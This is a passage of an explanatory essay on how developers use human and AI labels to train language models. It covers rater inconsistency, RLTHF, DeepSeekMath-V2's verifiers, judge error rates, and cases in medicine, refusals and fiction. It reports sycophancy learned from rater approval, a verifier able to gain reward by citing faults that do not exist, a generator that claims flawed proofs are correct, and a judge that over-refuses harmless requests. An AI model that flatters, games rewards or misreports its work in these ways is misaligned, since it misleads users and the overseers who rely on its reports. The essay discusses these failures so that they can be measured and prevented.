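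Labels for offensiveness are meant to record what people think. A model might predict this well, but it learned from what people wrote and rated in the past, so developers have to keep collecting human ratings to find out whether views have changed. Coyne also recommends reporting such labels as percentages instead of taking a majority vote. If 60% of a community finds a lyric offensive, a majority vote records only "offensive" and omits the disagreement.

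A label's authority, by contrast, depends on who gave it. Using a model to predict how a representative group would vote on a contested moral question doesn't give that group a say, just as predicting an election perfectly doesn't replace holding it. Coyne thinks labellers can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers agree to be bound by their decisions.

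One objection is that labellers can't be independent because the designers hire them and write the questions. Coyne replies that governments set up agencies that then act independently. That seems possible in principle, but he also notes that few preference datasets come from suitably representative groups. Most existing human labels therefore have no public authority that would be lost if a model replaced them. A company that claims such authority while removing labellers who disagree with its staff is passing off its own decisions as the public's.

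Even where human authority matters, people don't need to label every answer. In Collective Constitutional AI, a variant of Constitutional AI, a representative group chooses the principles and a model applies them.

### How well people measure what they think

In the chatbot comparisons that Zheng and colleagues ran in 2023, people agreed with one another about 80% of the time. The other 20% could be error. If every pair of answers has a better one, and each person picks it with the same probability, independently of the others, then 80% agreement means that each person is right about 89% of the time, because 0.89² + 0.11² is roughly 0.80.

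Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but on every pair 89% of people sincerely prefer one answer and 11% prefer the other. Two people chosen at random again agree 80% of the time. A majority vote would remove errors in the first case and a minority's views in the second. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases by the agreement rate, but they can by asking the same person twice. Someone with a settled view will repeat it, while someone who errs at random 11% of the time will contradict themselves on about 20% of pairs.

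Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such contradictions in two public datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM people rate a model's responses, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful a prompt is. When the same person had rated two very similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs. Some of the paired PluriHarms prompts did differ in harmfulness, so the 36% figure is too high as a measure of inconsistency. But on three pairs that asked for the same thing in different words, 17% of people's ratings still differed by more than 30 points. One person rated two requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

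In PRISM, 44 of the contradictions involved the same prompt and response. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of them as *non-attitudes*, meaning that the person probably had no preference to report. For example, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified another 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54, and may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second.

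Inattention explains some of this, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that the contradictions persisted among people who passed attention checks. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer can't easily screen for it when hiring. Retesting also doesn't reveal when labellers interpret a question differently from each other. If one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will be consistent while measuring different things.

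The choice of labellers can change the verdict. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of labellers rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Excluding the least consistent labellers reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency makes the labels too permissive. Another explanation is that someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so high ratings and consistency would go together even if neither made the labels more accurate. The researchers haven't tested whether removing inconsistent labellers leads to a better reward model.

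### When people approve of the wrong thing

People can consistently and sincerely prefer answers that a model should not be trained to give. Suppose raters without medical training tend to choose an answer that tells a patient on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe over one that warns against it. However many such raters the developer hires, a reward model trained on their choices will score the reassurance higher, and reinforcement learning will then make reassurance more common. The result is *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant could learn to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time.

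The raters in this example accurately reported what they liked, but the developer mistakenly used their approval as evidence about a medical fact. A pharmacist or the drug leaflet would have been a better source for that fact.

For some targets, no source is better than human labels. If a developer wants to know what a community finds offensive but discards people's answers because they are biased, only a model's guess is left. That guess comes from earlier human writing and ratings, and may add its own biases. It is usually more sensible to improve how the answers are collected. Ghafouri and colleagues don't want to abandon RLHF, and think it works reasonably well when one answer is clearly better than another. They suggest repeating a few items to see which answers are stable. They also cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option changed the results dramatically, so letting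 labellers say they have no preference might remove some of the noise.

### Sending doubtful labels to people

A developer who needs human judgment may not need it on every example. Lambert reports that sending some hard comparisons to people gives the best results, a finding that comes partly from Miranda and colleagues (2025). The difficulty is identifying the hard comparisons without having people look at all of them.

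Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this by looking for labels that conflict with the others:

1. GPT-4o picks the better answer in every pair, following written instructions.
2. A reward model trains on these choices and then scores the same pairs. For each pair, a script subtracts the score of the rejected answer from the score of the chosen one.
3. A large positive difference means that the label fits the general pattern, so the script treats it as safe. A strongly negative difference means that the label goes against the pattern, so the script reverses it. People relabel the doubtful pairs just above that cut-off.
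4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times so that the others don't drown them out, together with the labels that looked safe. The process then repeats.

Xu and colleagues took human labels from two existing datasets, one of dialogue and one of summaries. They ran this method on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. On new dialogue pairs, GPT-4o picked the same answer as people 74.7% of the time. The targeted reward model did so 89.6% of the time, with human labels for 6% of the dataset. On summaries, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%.

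They also trained models on each set of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to those from the same model before preference training.

| Labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling targeted pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
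| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing which pairs people label matters because random checks mostly confirm labels that were already right. In 1,000 dialogue pairs, GPT-4o's labels would differ from people's on about 253. Having people label 60 pairs at random would correct about 15 of these. Even if all 60 human labels corrected an error, 193 errors would remain, but the targeted method left about 104. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the reward model applying what it learned from the corrections to similar pairs.

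Xu and colleagues' model needed human labels to improve much on dialogue. After five rounds without them, agreement had risen only from 75.0% to 75.7%, compared with 87.7% when people labelled some pairs in each round. Labelling in every round and removing doubtful machine labels also mattered. With the same amount of human work but neither of these steps, five rounds reached only 75.8%.

The targeted labels even beat a fully human set. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the noisy human labels that their method leaves out. That is plausible, but the gap on summaries is only two points, and a model did the judging. Agreement of nearly 90% is also higher than people usually reach with each other on chatbot comparisons, so the labels in these tests may have been easier to predict than those a developer would collect.

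A larger concern is that the method can miss a consistent bias, because it looks for labels that break the pattern. If GPT-4o always prefers longer answers, its wrong choices of long answers will look like some of the safest labels in the dataset. Xu and colleagues have people check a few of the most confident labels at the start, but these make up fewer than one in a thousand of all pairs. That check should reveal whether GPT-4o has badly misunderstood the task, but it could easily miss a bias that affects one pair in fifty. A developer who uses targeting should also have people label a random sample, which would give an unbiased estimate of how many wrong labels remain.

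### From expert grades to machine labels

A person can also make the final judgment while a model looks for errors. In 2024 OpenAI built CriticGPT, a model that wrote critiques to help people find bugs in ChatGPT's code. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a similar arrangement for mathematical proofs, then found that they could remove the human judges.

Proofs are hard to grade automatically because they often have no final answer to check against a key, and even a correct answer can come from faulty reasoning. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek noticed that models trained only on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws. They built a better verifier in several steps.

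First, they collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with minor gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and then predict the expert's grade. Its reward for the grade was

1 − |predicted grade − expert grade|

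Under this reward, the verifier could get full reward for correctly giving a proof a 0 even if the faults it described didn't exist. The mathematicians therefore also graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues used these grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which judges whether the faults are real and justify the grade. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted grades were no less accurate. However, the quality scores came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to raise them.

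Shao and colleagues then trained the proof generator, using the verifier to supply the reward. The generator also had to grade its own proof, and 24% of the reward depended on how well it did so. A worthless proof earned 0.24 if the generator correctly explained why it was worthless, and nothing if the generator claimed it was perfect. They had found that without this kind of training, the generator tended to declare its proofs correct even when the separate verifier could easily find the flaws.

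As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and the mathematicians took longer to find them. Shao and colleagues began showing them several of the verifier's analyses of each proof. Checking whether a particular step divides by zero is much quicker than reading five pages in search of anything that might be wrong. It was also a job that the meta-verifier already did, so they automated the labelling:

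1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier gives several verdicts on whether the fault is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade survive, the proof gets that grade.
4. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets a 1.
5. In the remaining cases, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

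Running many analyses helps because each can find something the others missed. This procedure produced all the labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks found the labels well aligned with expert judgments, but the main text doesn't give the rate of agreement. Another developer would want to know that rate more than any other number before copying the method.

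The procedure guards better against false alarms than against missed errors. The meta-verifier can reject an invented fault, but it only examines faults that the verifier reports. If the verifier can't detect some kind of mistake, all its analyses will miss it, the flawed proof will get a label of 1, and the next verifier will be trained on that label. The generator may well miss the same kind of mistake, since each round's generator started from a copy of the verifier.

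The best evidence that this didn't go badly wrong comes from mathematicians, who graded the finished system's best proofs from three competitions. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed 64 separate checks by the model. When it failed to solve a problem fully, it usually identified the real faults in its proof. These results are encouraging, but the three competitions had only 24 problems in total, all of which experts knew how to solve and grade.

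A proof's validity doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so in principle nothing was lost when machine labels replaced the experts' grades. A developer who used machine labels for offensiveness would need to keep collecting human labels, because what people consider offensive could change.

### Proofs that few people can check

The final expert check is hard to carry out when models produce proofs faster than experts can review them. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that proofs for such problems are hard to verify without expert review. Eight months later, it published hundreds of proofs of this kind.

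On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

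OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

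Nobody yet knows how many serious errors remain. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that haven't been verified in Lean, which are more than half of the total. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

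Expert review can't easily fill this gap. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that specialists typically need months or years to accept a major result. If one specialist spent a month on each of the roughly 215 families without a Lean proof, the review would take about 18 years of work. At three hours per family, the model would have produced them all in under a month of ChatGPT Pro time. Hiring more labellers wouldn't help much, because few people are qualified to review any one of these results.

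OpenAI didn't release the manuscripts as training data, but a developer who wanted to train on them would face the same problem. If the developer asked mathematicians from other fields to choose the more convincing of two proofs, those mathematicians would have to judge mostly by clarity and confidence, so training would favour clear and confident proofs whether or not they were valid. The DeepSeek approach would also be risky, because the developer couldn't have experts grade enough of the verifier's verdicts to know its false positive rate on research mathematics.

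Lean avoids this because whether a proof passes doesn't depend on how persuasive it is or how many people can follow it. A sign error that breaks an argument would stop the proof from passing. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI announced solutions to ten longstanding problems in August, each with a complete Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks that in October, too, the company should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

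A developer building a training set could follow the same rule and accept only formalised proofs, but would lose over half of the results. The set would over-represent areas of mathematics that are easier to formalise. OpenAI plans to add more Lean proofs, which would reduce the loss.

Lean establishes that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but people would still have to confirm that the statement matches the original problem, that the assumptions are reasonable and that the result is new. These are mostly questions of fact, and a model might eventually answer them reliably. Whether a result matters is partly for mathematicians to decide. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found only seven relevant. Lean could in principle check all 30 proofs, but it couldn't judge their relevance.

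## Choosing a method for a given task

A developer can usually choose between these methods with a few hundred trusted labels and one small training run:

1. Look for an external check.
2. Build a pilot set by sampling from the generator and having qualified people label the samples.
3. Use it to measure the generator's hit rate and the judge's error rates.
4. Compare revising failed drafts with drawing new samples at the same cost.
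5. Choose a method, train a small model on the resulting data, and audit it with labels that the judge didn't supply.

The external check comes first because it can replace the judge and greatly reduce the work in later steps. Sometimes a developer can create a check by narrowing the task, as with the yes-or-no question about warfarin and ibuprofen. The developer should still test the check on a few solutions known to be right and a few known to be wrong.

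### What a pilot set can measure

Suppose the pilot set contains 100 good and 100 bad candidates, and the judge accepts 90 of the good ones and 20 of the bad ones. Its TPR is 0.9, its FPR is 0.2 and J is 0.70. The standard error of J is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.05

so the true J is probably between 0.60 and 0.80. The judge is clearly better than chance, but the pilot set gives only a rough idea of how clean the filtered data will be. The FPR could be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. With a hit rate of 30%, between 58% and 76% of the accepted examples would then be correct. With a hit rate of 5%, it would be between 14% and 28%.

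Confirming a very low FPR takes many more labels. If the judge accepts none of 100 bad candidates, its FPR could still be about 3%. In the earlier example, 90% precision at a 5% hit rate required an FPR below 0.5%. To confirm that, the judge would have to reject about 600 bad candidates without accepting any.

When only 5% of candidates are good, people have to label about 2,000 to find 100 good ones. The developer could take good examples from a textbook instead, but the judge may score textbook prose differently from the generator's. Labeling 100 of the candidates the judge accepted is cheaper and measures precision directly. However, it doesn't measure how many good candidates the judge rejected, and the result applies only to that generator and mix of prompts.

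The samples need to come from the generator itself because a judge's accuracy can vary a lot depending on which model's answers it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges grade answers to biology questions by two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was 5 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral's verdicts put it 13 points behind.

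### How many labels a judge can save

A developer may also want to know the hit rate on a much larger pool of candidates, or a student's accuracy after training. A judge can grade the whole pool, but its acceptance rate isn't the hit rate. The judge in the example would accept 41% of candidates if 30% were good. When its error rates are known, a simple formula corrects this:

hit rate = (acceptance rate − FPR) / J = (0.41 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.30

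In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show how uncertainty about the judge's error rates carries over into this estimate. Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, uses human labels on a random sample to measure how far off the judge's average is, then corrects the judge's average on the full pool by the same amount. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the error of this method. A refined version gives the judge less weight when it is unreliable.

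The table applies these formulas to the example, with 200 trusted labels, a true hit rate of 30% and unlimited verdicts from the judge.

| How the developer uses the 200 labels | Standard error of the hit rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ignores the judge and counts good examples in a random sample | 3.2 points |
| Measures TPR and FPR on 100 good and 100 bad examples, then uses the formula above | 4.2 points |
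| Uses prediction-powered inference | 2.8 points |
| Uses the version that weights the judge by its reliability | 2.5 points |

Using the judge in the most obvious way gives a worse estimate than ignoring it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons, though a judge did help on an easier benchmark. Their formula still works when the hit rate changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. But Mistral's error rates differed between Gemma and Qwen, and when Fiedler corrected both models' scores with a single set of error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind Qwen.

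Even the best method in the table makes 200 labels worth only about 350. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better than this weighted version under these conditions:

- Scores are right or wrong.
- The labelled examples are a random sample.
- The method doesn't use information about individual prompts.

If a judge agrees with the trusted labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right, it can at most double the value of each label, however many verdicts it gives.

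To see why, suppose the model is right 90% of the time. The example judge agrees with the trusted labels on 89% of its answers, so the limit applies. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge rejects 80 of the 100 wrong ones and 90 of the 900 right ones. More than half of its rejections are mistakes, so a rejection is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Dorner and colleagues' formula implies that 200 labels with this judge are worth at most 291 without it.

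In their experiments, the best possible saving rarely exceeded a factor of two, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model. Larger savings are possible if judging is much easier than the task itself. A related result shows that a judge that gives probabilities and makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to a factor of four.

This limit applies to measuring an average, so the judge can still filter well. In the example with 90% accuracy, filtering would raise the share of correct answers to 98%. But developers can't expect the same judge to replace most of the human labels in an audit.

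### Whether to revise or sample again

When a draft fails, the developer can ask the model to revise it or draw a new sample. For training data, a fair comparison counts the accepted examples each option produces per token. Suppose a new sample takes 1,000 tokens and succeeds 10% of the time, while a critique and rewrite take 2,000 tokens. Revision is worthwhile only if it repairs more than 20% of failed drafts.

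Revising answers without new information is seldom worthwhile on mathematics problems, at least for small models. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, comparing several prompting methods with a majority vote over repeated samples that used the same number of generated tokens. No method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten of them the method was reliably worse, and in all ten it was one in which the model inspected its own output. The largest model's accuracy was 3.6 to 10.1 points lower when it criticised and rewrote its answers than with the vote.

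The Reflexion method retries only when the model judges its own answer wrong. The smallest model judged every answer right, so it never retried. Developers who use such a method should log how often the model revises its answers.

Larger revision budgets may also go to waste. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) reports that 35% of initial solutions stopped changing after one revision, and 75% had stopped by the end of the budget. A method that detects this and uses the remaining compute for new samples matched majority voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks.

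Error messages make revision more useful. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models the error from each failed program and allowed up to four repairs. The share of problems solved rose by 5 to 17 percentage points on one programming benchmark and by 16 to 30 on another, mostly in the first two rounds. The models repaired about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, which the message identifies, but only about 45% of errors where the program ran and gave the wrong output.

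Part of that gain comes from having more attempts at the same tests. Arimbur also compared repair with drawing new samples and found that repair was more advantageous for more capable models. A developer can use self-reflection in any of the methods below, but should use it only when the critique adds usable information.

### The table of choices

The pilot set shows which row of this table to start from. "Yes" in the second column means the judge's FPR is low enough for the hit rate and the precision the developer needs.

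| Does the model produce good examples? | Does it recognise them? | What to try first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Often | Yes | Synthetic data, filtered by the model |
| Often | No | Synthetic data, with an external check or human review |
| Sometimes, but less reliably than it recognises them | Yes | AI feedback |
| Almost never | Yes | Examples from people or a stronger model, with this model as the judge |
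| Almost never | No | Human demonstrations, then human labels |

AI feedback needs some good samples, so the number of samples per prompt matters. If 10% of a model's answers are good, 18% of random pairs contain one good and one bad answer, and 81% contain two bad ones. With eight answers per prompt, 57% of prompts have at least one good answer to compare with a bad one.

The table can mislead when a judge is reliable only on easy questions. Suppose a generator writes 800 answers to easy questions and 200 to hard ones:

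| Questions | Right before filtering | TPR | FPR | J | Right after filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 70% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 98% |
| Hard | 10% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 13% |
| All | 58% | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 84% |

Nearly all the accepted answers to hard questions are wrong, despite a respectable overall J of 0.70, and the hard questions may be the ones the student most needs to learn. A developer can split the pilot set by difficulty, much as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* separates kinds of output, and choose a row for each part. Here, the model can filter answers to easy questions, but people or an external check must handle answers to the hard ones.

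A model in the last row may be unable to solve or grade a puzzle reliably but still able to write a program that does, as Claude did for the puzzles in RESYN. Once the developer has tested the program, it can serve as an external check. A judge that passes the pilot test can still fail later if reinforcement learning produces answers that exploit it, so AI feedback requires fresh labels during training.

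### A small training run

Clean data doesn't guarantee a better student, so the developer should test it on a small scale before producing the full dataset. The test should compare at least three versions of the student, one trained without the new data, one with unfiltered new data and one with filtered new data. Without the version that omits the new data, the developer might not notice that the data does harm. *Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) describes an advertising system that got worse when its developers added a full pool of synthetic data to the real data. The system improved when they added only examples selected by their estimated effect on training.

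Comparing training on filtered and unfiltered data shows whether the filter is worth using. In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025), researchers took a model that handles both text and images and trained it on its own output. On the hardest mathematics tasks, it succeeded 16% of the time after training on unfiltered examples and 23% after training on filtered ones.

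The audit should use new prompts, with labels from people or an external check, because even a different judge may make the same errors as the first.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a way to compare an old model with a new one using fewer labels. Suppose both answer 500 questions and give the same answer to 400. Those 400 can't affect the difference in accuracy, so people need to check only the other 100. If the new model is right on 50 questions that the old one got wrong, and the reverse happens on 25, accuracy has risen by 5 points with a standard error of 1.7. Testing the two models on separate sets of 500 questions would take 1,000 labels and give a standard error of about 3 points.

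A judge can choose which disagreements people label, favoring the most suspicious ones, as long as every disagreement has some chance of being chosen and the analysis accounts for those chances. A bad judge then wastes labels but doesn't invalidate the result. The method works best for short answers that a program can compare, because two essays on the same question will nearly always differ.

### Competition mathematics with known answers

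Here the answer key is an external check, so the developer doesn't need a judge at first. If each answer is an integer from 0 to 999, a model will rarely be right by luck. With five multiple-choice options, a blind guess would earn a reward one time in five, so it would be better to remove the options.

The pilot run can use the answer key instead of people to grade attempts. Suppose the model attempts each problem 16 times. Problems with both right and wrong attempts are suitable for reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the key. If the model fails all 16 attempts at a problem, the developer can draw more samples, add easier problems or get worked solutions from a stronger model. Asking the model to review its own failed attempts would probably be a poor use of compute.

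Developers also use a trained model to write data for the next one. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes this for a model that works with images and physical tasks. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, its developers had the model generate four lines of reasoning for each query in a set that already had answers, and filtered them by three criteria. They trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the roughly one million examples that remained, then continued with reinforcement learning.

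DeepSeek departed further from this procedure by training a model to grade whole proofs. A developer who only wants correct answers can skip that step, but one who wants valid proofs needs either a proof checker or a grader that experts have tested.

### Refusals of dangerous requests

The right response to a borderline request depends on a policy that the developer has to write, and no answer key can cover every such request. Models can usually produce and recognise refusals, so the first row of the table seems to apply, but refusing only when the policy requires it is harder.

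The pilot set should therefore include dangerous requests and harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about which cleaning products are unsafe to mix. A judge that always prefers a refusal would be right on every dangerous request (J = 1) and wrong on every harmless one (J = −1), so the developer needs to measure the two groups separately.

If the judge does well on both, the developer can use the written policy for self-reflection and then for AI feedback, as in Constitutional AI. People who know the policy should label the requests on which the judge is unreliable, along with a random sample of the rest. The developer also needs them to measure the final failure rate. If 99% of the model's answers are already safe and the judge agrees with people on 95%, the judge can't cut the number of human labels by more than half under the assumptions of Dorner and colleagues' limit. The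 judge can still help people find failures to study.

Anthropic's published work suggests that the generator deserves more attention than it gets in this procedure. In tests by Kutasov and colleagues, changing how the model wrote its responses reduced harmful actions far more than using a judge to select among them. Those tests involved a model acting on its own rather than refusing requests, but a developer could use a small run to compare instructions for writing refusals in the same way.

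### Medical advice

A drug reference can settle many factual questions, so the developer should start with questions it covers. The generator and the judge both use the relevant passage, and pharmacists or doctors label the pilot set.

The developer should record the exact passage behind each answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that their two larger judges detected unsupported claims somewhat better with the original passage than with one retrieved afterwards. But the best setup had an F1 score of only 0.61 on a benchmark of information-seeking dialogue. F1 combines precision and the share of relevant cases found, and a perfect score is 1. A judge with a score of 0.61 would be far too unreliable to approve medical advice without expert review.

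Their tests also differ from this procedure in using planted errors and scoring the student on how similar its answers are to reference answers. For medical advice, experts should label the generator's own errors by how much harm each error could cause.

The number of expert labels needed depends on how much risk the developer will accept. If experts find no dangerous errors in a random sample of 300 accepted answers, the true rate is probably below 1%, but a dataset of 10,000 answers could still contain nearly 100 dangerous errors. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers with no dangerous errors. At three minutes per answer, experts would need 150 hours to check them.

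Filtered synthetic data is a sensible choice only where a reference covers the question and the audited error rate meets the requirement. For other questions, such as how to weigh a treatment's side effects for a patient with several illnesses, clinicians should write the answers or at least a reference for the judge. A developer who uses a model's verdicts as the reward, as in the medical project that Liu and colleagues mention, should measure that model's errors on the student's answers before training and again as those answers change.

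### Fiction in a language the model knows poorly

Suppose a developer wants a model to write short stories in a language that barely appears in its training data. The developer should ask native readers of a pilot set whether the language is correct and whether each story is good. Readers will mostly agree about the language but differ in their taste in stories, so the developer should record the share who liked each one.

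If most drafts contain broken sentences and the judge can't tell them from fluent ones, the model belongs in the last row of the table. A spellchecker can reject some bad drafts, but it can't identify natural dialogue. Asking several models to vote may not help either. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows how to correct estimates from several imperfect labellers without any trusted labels, but the method assumes that the labellers' errors are independent after accounting for features such as item difficulty. Models that were all trained on too little text in a language are likely to share some mistakes for that reason.

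The developer should begin with stories by native writers, used with their permission. Preference labels suit fiction in principle, but comparing two unreadable stories would teach the model little about good writing. After training the model on these stories, the developer can repeat the pilot. If readers find a fifth of the model's drafts worth reading, they can start comparing several drafts per prompt. The model can take over some of the judging only if its verdicts match those of new readers on new stories.
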